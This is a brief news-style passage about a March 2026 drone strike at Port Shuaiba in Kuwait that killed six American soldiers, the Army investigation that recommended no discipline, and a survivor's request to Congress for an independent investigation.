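On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The radar did not detect the drone, so the defenders had no target to judge, as at the barracks near Dhahran. No alarm sounded. An Army investigation concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties and recommended no discipline, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who survived the attack, has asked Congress for an independent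 investigation.
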